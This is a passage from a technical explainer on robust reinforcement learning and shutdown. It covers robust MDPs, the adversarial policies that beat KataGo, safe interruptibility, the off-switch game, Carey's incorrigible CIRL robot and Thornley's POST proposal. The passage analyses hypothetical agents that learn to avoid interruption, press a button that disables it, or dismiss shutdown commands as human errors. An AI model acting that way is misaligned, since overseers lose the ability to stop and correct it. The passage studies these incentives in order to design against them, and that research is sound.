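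Finally, other actors may search for the agent's weaknesses. Unlike sunlight or a sticking valve, they can change their approach once the designer has fixed one. Protection against one kind of trouble may not help against another. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested CAMP, a defence designed for manipulated environments, against agents trained to make the defended agent fail. CAMP did not stop them.

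### A sensor that may fail

Suppose the controller has two ways to heat the house on a winter night. Action A relies on a sensor to heat only the rooms in use. It yields 10 if the sensor works and -20 if the sensor fails. Action B follows a fixed schedule and always yields 7. If the sensor fails with probability $p$, the expected return of A is

$$10(1-p) - 20p = 10 - 30p$$

At a failure rate of 5%, A is worth 8.5, so an agent trained for normal conditions chooses A. Now suppose the engineer knows only that the rate could be as high as 20%. At that rate A is worth 4, so an agent that maximises the worst case chooses B, which is worth 7 at either rate. Choosing B leaves the household 1.5 units worse off than choosing A if the rate is 5%, but 3 units better off if it is 20%.

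The engineer does not know the sensor's failure rate, so the "worst case" here means the worst failure rate. A yields -20 on a night when the sensor fails, but the calculation still averages over good and bad nights at that rate.

### The robust Markov decision process

The robust Markov decision process extends this comparison to long sequences of decisions. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits it to two publications of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973. The model replaces the single transition function $T$ with a set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible transition functions, the uncertainty set, and the agent solves

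$$\max_\pi \; \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; J(\pi, T)$$

where $J(\pi, T)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if the environment follows $T$.

This resembles a game in which the agent commits to a policy, and an adversary who knows the policy then picks the transition function that gives it the lowest expected return. The adversary is a mathematical device, and nobody in the house needs to be hostile for it to apply.

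Comparing every policy under every transition function would take far too long. In an ordinary decision process, the agent avoids this by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The robust Bellman equation does the same for the worst case:

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

For each action, the agent finds the transition probabilities that make the action least valuable. It then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. To compute $V$, the agent can start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by $\gamma$ or less, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, less than 1% of the original error remains after 44 rounds.

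In the heating example, suppose every evening begins in the same state and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent always chooses B, the value of that state satisfies $V = 7 + 0.9V$, so $V = 70$. Choosing A for one evening and B afterwards has a worst-case value of $4 + 0.9 \times 70 = 67$, so B remains the better choice.

### Why the uncertainty must be separable

The equation lets the adversary pick the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. That is legitimate only if the separate picks always combine into a transition function that belongs to $\mathcal{T}$. Researchers call a set with this property rectangular. Formally, it is a product of separate sets, one for each pair of state and action:

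$$\mathcal{T} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{T}_{s,a}$$

A house holds heat equally well in the morning and the evening, so uncertainty about its insulation links the two. Suppose a draughty house gives the controller a penalty of 6 in the evening, because the bedroom cools before bedtime, and none in the morning. A well-insulated house gives no penalty in the evening and 6 in the morning, because the preheated bedroom gets too hot. The daily penalty is 6 in either house. If the engineer still treats morning and evening as separate, the adversary can combine a draughty evening with a well-insulated morning. The agent then prepares for a daily penalty of 12, even though no house can be both draughty and well insulated.

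Engineers accept such distortions because the general problem is hard. Grand-Clément proves this with a case in which the agent has no decisions to make. It moves through a network of places and earns 1 whenever it is at its starting place. The adversary sets the probability of each move, but the probabilities of the moves into each place must also add up to one, so its choices at different places constrain each other. The adversary tries to keep the agent away from the starting place for as long as possible, and the best way would be a round trip that visits every place exactly once. Computing the worst-case return therefore shows whether such a trip exists. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, for which nobody has found an efficient general method.

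Separability by state alone also allows an efficient solution if the set includes every mixture of its members, but the best policy may then have to choose its actions at random. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that these two forms of separability are in general the only ones that allow a solution by an equation of this kind. Even then, every update involves a minimisation over transition probabilities, which can take too much computation to be practical, according to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

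### When the set is too wide

In the sensor example, the agent switches from A to B when the highest rate it has to consider passes 10%. An engineer who has recorded 5 failures in 100 nights knows the rate only roughly. A standard 95% confidence interval reaches up to about 11.3%, at which A is worth 6.6, so the agent chooses B. After 50 failures in 1,000 nights, the interval ends at about 6.5%. A is then worth at least 8.0 and the agent chooses A. The sensor has not improved, but the additional records save the household 1.5 units a night. (The calculation assumes that the rate is stable and that one failure does not make another more likely.)

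A wider uncertainty set gives a more reliable guarantee. If the set contains the true transition function with 95% probability, the policy achieves at least its worst-case return over the set with at least 95% probability. An engineer who wants 99.9% needs a wider set and has to accept a lower guaranteed return.

Researchers may widen the set even further for mathematical convenience. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the agent then returns to the start. It does not know which button is which, but each button always leads to the same state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy without memory can guarantee an expected return of only 2.37, by tossing a coin every time. A policy with memory tosses a coin once, sees where the button leads, and presses the good button from then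 on, for an expected return of 4.29.

Suppose the engineer adds all mixtures of the two cases to the set, as the efficient methods for state-by-state uncertainty require. The adversary can then make each button lead to the good state half the time, so the agent has nothing to learn and the best guarantee falls to 2.37. If the engineer also treats the uncertainty about each button separately, the adversary can make both buttons lead to the bad state, and the guarantee falls to 0. The buttons are the same in all three calculations, but a designer who relied on the last one would conclude that no policy was worth having.

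The survey describes two attempts to recover some of the lost return. One uses sets that keep some of the links between states. The other is a distributionally robust version of the problem, in which the adversary picks a probability distribution over conditions from a limited set, so the designer can account for extreme conditions being rare. This version tends to produce less cautious policies, but the survey still lists choosing a proper set as an open problem.

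### Training an agent to cope

When an agent works from camera images or controls a robot's joints, there are too many states for an exact calculation, so designers usually expose it to disturbances during training instead.

Domain randomisation does this in a simulator. At the start of each practice run, the simulator draws quantities such as friction, weight or sensor noise from ranges that the designer has chosen. The agent maximises its average return over these draws:

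$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mu}\left[J(\pi, T)\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of simulated conditions. The method is simple because nobody has to find the worst case, but it does not protect against the worst case either. If training draws the sensor's failure rate evenly from 0 to 16%, the average rate is 8%. A is then worth 7.6 on average and the agent chooses it, although A is worth only 5.2 when the rate is 16%. A robust agent with the same range would choose B. Randomisation can work better than this example suggests if the agent has a memory, because it can then learn to recognise a failing sensor and change its behaviour, much as it did with the buttons.

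Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used a second agent to find hard conditions. One agent learned to make a simulated robot walk or balance, while the other pushed on the robot's body and received the negative of the first agent's reward. The researchers trained them in turn, holding one fixed while the other learned. The limit on the adversary's force serves as the uncertainty set. If the adversary is too strong, the robot always falls and learns little, and if it is too weak, the robot learns to withstand only trivial disturbances. The adversary is also not guaranteed to find the worst push, because it is itself a learning agent.

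Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, dealt with wrong observations by adding a penalty to the training objective. In simplified form, the penalty is

$$\kappa \sum_s \max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})\big)$$

$B(s)$ is the set of readings that an adversary could substitute for the true state $s$, $D$ measures how much the substitution changes the action probabilities, and $\kappa$ is a weight. The penalty is large if a small error in the reading can change what the agent does. This makes sense because an adversary can reduce the return by at most a multiple of the largest change in action probabilities.

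Suppose the heating controller switches the boiler on at 18.9 degrees and off at 19.1, and the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree. Training with the penalty would smooth this sudden switch, but the controller would also react less sharply to real changes of half a degree, which can reduce task performance. The penalty would not help with the six-degree error caused by the afternoon sun, because that error lies far outside $B(s)$.

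Both teams reported that their robust agents sometimes performed better than ordinary agents even without any disturbance. No agent can beat the best possible policy under normal conditions, but ordinary training of a neural network often stops at a policy well short of the best, and training under harder conditions can lead to a better one. The measured loss in performance therefore depends on how good the ordinary agent was.

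There is still no general figure for how much these methods reduce performance. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on language models, notes that safeguards can reduce usefulness or raise costs, and lists this trade-off as an open challenge. The reduction is easier to measure in a game, because two versions of a program can play each other.

### How superhuman Go programs lost to weak players

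In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which should favour robustness because it always faces an opponent that benefits from its mistakes.

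The adversary learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It could query the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but had no access to the network's weights. When planning ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's moves.

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, or looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this strategy with a rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer affect the result. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. The modified program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither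 searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both did.

A second adversary exploited a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. The adversary won more than 97% of its games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

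The adversary beats KataGo, a program that beats human professionals, but the adversary loses even to amateurs. Expert players could also learn its strategy and use it against several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Testing KataGo only against ordinary opponents would not have revealed the weakness.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had created the first by starting some of the program's practice games from positions with dangerous rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training the program against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the program. For the third, they built a new program with a vision transformer, because some suspected that the convolutional networks in earlier programs focused too much on small areas of the board. They then trained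 new adversaries against each defended program.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same program, more search | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
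| After nine rounds of adversarial training | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same program, more search | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks high because the transformer program had little training and because the figure includes the original adversary's training. The extra training for this attack took less computing power than training the program did.

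The defences worked well against attacks that the programs had trained against. Before May 2024, the developers added positions from two recent adversaries to KataGo's practice games. One adversary's win rate then fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%. But a new adversary used another version of the ring attack to beat the same program in 75% of their games. People can hardly tell these versions apart, and an amateur can defend against all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring first. KataGo had evidently learned to recognise particular rings but not the attack in general.

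Nine rounds of adversarial training gave KataGo some protection. One new adversary won 81% of its games when the hardened program used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096 steps. Another adversary, which had more training, won 59% at 4,096 steps. The hardened program was also weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against it, 16 percentage points more than the 50% expected between equal programs. Tseng and colleagues had accepted this risk in advance, and had devoted 18% of the training games to the adversary. They also point out that playing Go well and being robust don't fundamentally conflict, since a perfect player would do both. The 16-point loss is therefore a result of this training method.

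*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that improved both performance and robustness. It alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers so that the network can combine local detail with a view of the whole board. Its win rate against a set of KataGo opponents was 60.9%, compared with 53.6% for a purely convolutional network. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the success rate of the ring attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is encouraging, but the test used only old attacks. KataGo's defended versions also did well against old attacks and then lost to new ones, so the design still needs to be tested against an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

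Finding attacks takes a lot of computing power, which limits how many a program can train on. In the nine-round contest, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing power. It searches for situations in which an agent fails, without having to train an adversary. Such a method could make it practical to train on a wider variety of weaknesses, although it has not yet been shown to close the gap in Go.

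### Measuring robustness

These results are hard to express with a single number. The most direct measure is the worst return over a stated uncertainty set, reported next to the return under normal conditions. For games, researchers use exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent can gain against an agent than against a perfect player. If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and the players take both colours equally often, the best possible opponent averages 0.5 against a perfect player. An adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47. It could be higher, because nobody can compute the best possible opponent in Go.

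Tseng and colleagues propose three further measures. An agent is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any moment and reliably do much better. The heating controller fails this test when the sun shines on its thermometer, because any resident would notice that the room was cold. Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train a successful adversary. Tests can only set an upper limit on this amount, since an attack that needs less may always exist. Inference-compute robustness is how quickly an agent overcomes an adversary as it uses more computation to choose each action. Giving the May 2024 version of KataGo sixteen times as much search cut the adversary's win rate only from 75% to 56%.

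The right measure of robustness depends on the source of the trouble. A fixed list of faults is a fair test of how a controller handles sunlight and sticking valves, because neither changes when an engineer fixes the controller. It would be a poor test if the neighbour who sleeps next to the boiler discovered that a lamp beside the outdoor thermometer keeps the boiler quiet at night, because the neighbour could look for another trick once the engineer had trained the controller to ignore the lamp.

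## Can a learning agent be interrupted without learning to avoid interruption?

When the resident with a fever turns up the heating at three in the morning, her override becomes part of the experience the controller learns from. Training may then favour behaviour that leads to fewer overrides if overridden nights earn less reward, or to more overrides if those nights earn more.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that has an incentive to avoid interruption. The robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching has a higher reward because it is more important. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, somebody shuts it down and carries it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside, so the robot has more incentive to stay indoors and sort. They change the task the robot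 learns, even though the designer's reward was correct.

### Two learning rules at the study door

Suppose a household robot carries laundry to the washing machine. It earns a reward of 10 for taking a short route through the study and 8 for taking a detour over the landing. A resident works in the study, and half the time she stops the robot at the door, so it earns 0 for that trip.

Whether the robot learns to avoid her depends on how it updates its action-values. Two classic methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, both correct one value after every step. Sarsa's rule is

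$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $a'$ is the action the robot actually takes in the next state $s'$. Q-learning uses the best available next action instead:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

At the study door, the robot can continue for a return of 10 or stop for a return of 0. The resident's command forces it to stop. For simplicity, we assume $\gamma = 1$ and no reward for the walk to the door.

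Sarsa moves the value of the short route towards 10 when the robot goes on and towards 0 when the resident stops it. Over many trips the value approaches $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$, which is less than 8, so the robot learns to take the detour. The robot may switch before the value reaches 5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 10, three interruptions in a row reduce the value to 7.29.

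Q-learning updates the value of the short route towards 10 on every trip, because continuing remains the best action at the door even when the resident stops the robot. The value stays at 10, so the robot keeps using the short route.

Sarsa's choice of the detour is correct for the behaviour it evaluates. It is an on-policy method, which means that it learns the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, interruptions included. With those interruptions, the short route yields 5 on average and the detour 8. Q-learning is off-policy, which means that it learns about the best behaviour while the agent follows another. Its robot takes the short route and earns 3 units less per trip than the Sarsa robot, which is the loss due to interruptibility in this example. The loss depends on how often the resident steps in. If she stops the robot on fewer than 20% of trips, the short route yields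 more than 8 on average, and both robots take it.

The Q-learning robot also never learns that the resident dislikes being disturbed, so it will come to her door every day, and she will have to stop it whenever she wants to be left alone.

### What the guarantee says

Orseau and Armstrong turn this difference between the methods into a formal property. They represent an interruption by three things: a function $I(s)$ that indicates whether somebody has called for an interruption in state $s$, a policy $\pi^{INT}$ that the agent must follow while interrupted, and a probability $\theta_t$ that the call takes effect at time $t$. If the agent's own policy is $\pi$, its actual behaviour is

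$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a|s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a|s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s)$$

At the study door, $\pi^{INT}$ always stops the robot. When nobody calls for an interruption, $I(s)$ is 0 and the robot follows its own policy.

The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and any $\pi^{INT}$, some sequence of probabilities $\theta_t$ that rises to 1 makes the following gap disappear:

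$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{*}(s_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t)\right] = 0$$

The agent reaches the states $s_t$ while being interrupted, but both values assume that it will never be interrupted again. $V^*$ is the value under the best policy. A safely interruptible agent therefore eventually behaves as well as it could if nobody were going to interrupt it. In a weaker version of the definition, the gap between the two values only has to disappear on average over time.

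The odd feature is $\theta_t$, because it means that the stop button sometimes has to fail. Q-learning can find the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If the resident stopped the robot at the study door on every trip and the command always worked, the robot would never enter the study and could not learn what going on was worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some commands fail, and have both the failures and the agent's random exploration become rarer over time. One of their schedules is

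$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s)}}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the agent explores at random, $n(s)$ is the number of times it has visited state $s$, and $c$ and $c'$ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. With $c' = 1$, one command in ten fails after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. The agent draws again at each step, so after 100 visits a command that stands for two steps fails at both only about 1% of the time. A smaller $c'$ makes failures rarer, but the agent then learns more slowly about the states where people often interrupt it.

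This condition is awkward for a button meant to prevent harm. So is the Q-learning proof's requirement of a finite set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot that falls downstairs and breaks cannot get back to the landing, and preventing such falls is a good reason to have a stop button. The remaining conditions are more technical. Rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink, but not too fast.

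Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under these conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible and standard Sarsa is not. Their slightly modified version, Safe-Sarsa, is safely interruptible because its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption. At the study door, the robot's own policy would nearly always continue, so the value of the short route approaches 10 again.

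They also prove the weaker property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist being shut down. The probability that an interruption command fails at step $t$ is $1/\log(t+1)$, which falls very slowly. With natural logarithms, about 7% of commands would still fail after a million steps, which would take 28 years for a controller that acts every fifteen minutes.

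Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all learning algorithms can have this property. They name policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, as an unclear case. They also point out that some interruptions should influence an agent's plans. If a technician will switch off the boiler for an hour at two o'clock, the controller should warm the house beforehand. An agent that always acts as if nobody will interrupt it again would not prepare in this way.

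### Interruptions from outside the agent

The laundry robot's Q-learning works because the resident's command changes the robot's action. Suppose she instead picks the robot up at the study door and puts it in a cupboard. The robot's action is still to go on, but this now leads to the washing machine on half its trips and to the cupboard on the rest. Q-learning therefore gives going on a value of 5, and the robot takes the detour, as it did with Sarsa. Using the value of the best next action does not prevent this, because both outcomes follow from the same action.

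To get this guarantee, a designer must therefore send the stop command through the agent's action selection and record the forced action as the action taken. The heating controller's dial should make the controller itself select "boiler on". If the dial switches the boiler on directly while the controller's log records "boiler off", the controller will learn that leaving the boiler off warms the house. The guarantee also doesn't cover pulling out the plug.

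*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes Q-learning's approach as a form of ignorance. The agent acts as if it will always behave optimally in future, so the possibility that somebody will change its behaviour does not affect its choices. The review contrasts this with indifference, where a designer adds a term to the reward so that the agent gains nothing by avoiding or seeking shutdown. According to the review, Armstrong later showed that the two are equivalent in a certain sense.

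With several agents, one agent's interruption becomes part of another's environment. If the resident stops one laundry robot in a narrow corridor, a second robot behind it may lose its reward even though nobody interrupted it. The second robot could learn to stay away from the one that people often stop. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines safe interruptibility for this setting and gives each agent its own interruption scheme. For agents that learn independently, it proposes detecting interruptions and excluding the affected experience from learning. However, Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes can itself introduce bias.

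In 2017, Leike and colleagues made interruption a standard test in AI Safety Gridworlds, a collection of small simulated environments. The agent has to cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. A short detour leads to a button that disables the interruption. If the reward counts interrupted episodes, it favours pressing the button, but the researchers judge the agent by a separate measure that the agent cannot observe.

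Langlois and Everitt continued this line of work in 2021 by studying agents whose actions people modify. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) looks at the period after training instead. It points out that how the learning algorithm treats interruptions matters while the agent is learning, but once the policy is fixed, all that matters is whether the policy evades shutdown. A heating controller that keeps learning in the house never has a fixed policy, so how its algorithm treats interruptions continues to matter.

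### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility prevents the agent from learning anything from an interruption, but people usually have a reason for stopping a machine. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that treats the use of its off switch as evidence about what people want.

In their model, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot considers an act whose utility to the person is $U$. It can carry out the act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off has a utility of 0.

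Suppose the heating controller has detected no movement since Friday evening and could turn off the heating for the weekend. There is a 60% chance that the family has gone away, in which case turning it off is worth 10, and a 40% chance that somebody is ill in bed, in which case it is worth -10. For now, suppose also that the person who answers the controller never makes a mistake.

| Controller's choice | Family away (60%) | Somebody in bed (40%) | Expected value |
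|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | -10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 10 | 0 | **6** |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the person blocks the act only when it would do harm. The result does not depend on these numbers. With a faultless person, deferring is worth

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(U, 0)\right] \;\ge\; \max\left(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\right)$$

and the right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options. Deferring is strictly better whenever the act might be either good or bad. If the agent is already sure which it is, it gains nothing by deferring, but it also loses nothing.

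The agent has an incentive to keep its off switch only because the person's decision is connected to the value of the act. If a random event switched off the controller half the time, waiting would be worth $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1$, and the controller would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this comparison to explain why an agent that treats the person as an ordinary part of its environment has no positive incentive to keep its off switch.

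Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice at rate $e$, whether or not the act is good. She lets a good act go ahead with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e)(10) + 0.4e(-10) = 6 - 10e$$

Acting is worth 2, so deferring is best only if $e$ is below 0.4. If the act is good with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least 0.5, and the stakes stay the same, the limit is $e < 1-q$. The controller should defer only to a person who errs less often than it would acting alone. When $q$ is 0.95, for example, she must err less than 5% of the time. A better motion sensor would raise $q$ and so lower the limit on human error, while an overconfident controller that wrongly put $q$ at 0.95 would override people whose judgement was better than its own.

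Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would make the trip more dangerous. For a more realistic kind of error, they assume that people are most likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to defer is

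$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

$\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the act go ahead, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to the value of the act. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

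Greater uncertainty about what people want gives a robot more incentive to defer to them, but a robot that knows nothing about their wishes cannot pick a useful act to propose. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Excess uncertainty reduced this value more when the robot had more acts to choose from. Each question also takes up a resident's time, which the basic game leaves out.

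Later work examines how much the robot can learn from the person's behaviour. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game in which the value of the act is drawn at random and only the person learns it. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person communicates a preference and the robot estimates her utilities from it. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If her rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, but may not be sufficient.

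A robot can't always infer a person's goal from her actions, because the same action may be best under more than one goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses this problem. For example, a resident who turns down the heating may want to save money or may be hot. If turning it down is the only sensible action in both cases, and both goals were equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely after the robot sees her do it, however rational she is. The paper links this limit to robots that fail to accept correction.

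The original game also involves only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the setting to repeated decisions and prove that if an agent gains by acting alone instead of asking in some state, doing so cannot make the person worse off. The proof assumes that the agent's and the person's incentives share a common potential function and that the person does not benefit merely from being asked more often. A language model played the person in their main experiment, so the behaviour of real overseers remains untested.

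### When the agent has the wrong model

The off-switch argument assumes that the robot understands how the person's choices relate to her utility. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when a programmer gets this wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's reward function while trying to maximise it.)

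In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and -50 if $\theta$ is 1. The person knows the value of $\theta$, but the robot considers both values equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot's formula is $2 + 52\theta$, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

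Adding an off switch does not help. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing, whatever $\theta$ is. No instruction from the person can change this, because the robot assumes that people choose the best action at least 99% of the time and, by its own formula, shutting down is never best. It therefore treats an instruction to shut down as one of their rare mistakes.

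The faulty robot meets the harmful case, $\theta = 1$, in 5% of all games and loses 50 each time, which reduces the average by 2.5. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average would be $0.95 \times 2 - 2.5 = -0.6$. If the programmer instead hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. The average is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$.

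Hard-coding fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey's robot plans ahead and takes its own switch into account, unlike a Q-learning agent that ignores future interruptions, so the faulty version avoids the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it works properly, so it does nothing useful. Carey also tries a compensatory reward, which gives the robot on shutdown the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if the robot gains even slightly by avoiding it, for example by using the switch's parts for something else.

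One reply is that the theorem remains true, since it assumes a robot with correct beliefs. Carey accepts this but thinks it misses the purpose of an off switch, which people need most when something else has already gone wrong. Milli and colleagues proposed a more practical remedy in 2017. Their robot first follows the person's orders for a fixed number of steps and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it continues to obey. This would catch many errors, but Carey describes a robot whose software represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. That robot predicts the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the check and then always takes the bad action.

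Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defends the reasoning behind the off-switch game against broader pessimism about shutdown. He argues that a shutdown request is credible evidence that continuing would be harmful, especially if people explain how serious the danger is, so an agent that cares about people's preferences would have good reason to comply. He thinks anyone who predicts otherwise has to argue that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, and that an agent can be imperfectly aligned without being either. He also notes that Neth disputes the off-switch result.

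Thorstad's reply is convincing for an agent that misjudges the value of its actions but still understands a warning. It does not help with Carey's faulty robot, which takes the warning for a mistake. The disagreement depends on how often real errors lead an agent to dismiss warnings this way, which neither author measures. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and an agent that has no incentive to remove it. Engineers could build the module without settling the dispute. Ensuring that the agent has no incentive to remove it is harder, because this must hold even when the agent's reward and beliefs contain errors.

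### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

In work that Thorstad discusses, Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can press a shutdown button, prevent others from pressing it, or leave it alone. Under certain assumptions about rational choice, the agent will reliably prevent others from pressing the button if it prefers what it can get with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what follows a press. One assumption is that the agent does not care about tampering with the button as such. Thorstad objects that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about tampering once they had asked it to shut down.

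Thornley proposes removing the preference that leads agents to resist shutdown by training them to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition abbreviated as POST. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run until shutdown. A laundry robot that satisfies POST would prefer carrying four loads before a shutdown at noon to carrying three, but it would have no preference between four loads with a shutdown at noon and eight with a shutdown at six. According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), such an agent could still pursue its goals effectively. It would plausibly not spend resources on making one trajectory length more likely than another, and so would not resist shutdown.

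This deliberately violates completeness, the first of Bowling and colleagues' conditions for expressing a goal as a reward. The team therefore trains agents with a reward that depends on their earlier choices. An agent plays the same small game several times in a row, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same trajectory length. The reward also depends on how much the agent collected relative to the most it could have collected in that length of time, so longer runs do not automatically earn more.

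In a simplified version, each earlier run of the same length multiplies the reward by 0.9. An agent that does its best within each run and picks the long run four times earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439$. If it picks each length twice, it earns $1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8$. An agent that cannot remember its earlier choices does best on average by picking each length with equal probability.

The researchers score the result on two measures, which they call Neutrality and Usefulness. As Thorstad sets them out, for a policy $\pi$ and trajectory lengths $l$ they are

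$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi) = -\sum_l \Pr(l|\pi)\log_2 \Pr(l|\pi)$$

$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi) = \sum_l \Pr(l|\pi)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[C|l]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_l}[C|l]}$$

where $C$ is the number of coins the agent collects and $\pi^*_l$ is the policy that collects the most coins in a run of length $l$. With two lengths, an even split gives a Neutrality of 1, a split of 90 to 10 gives about 0.47, and always choosing the same length gives 0.

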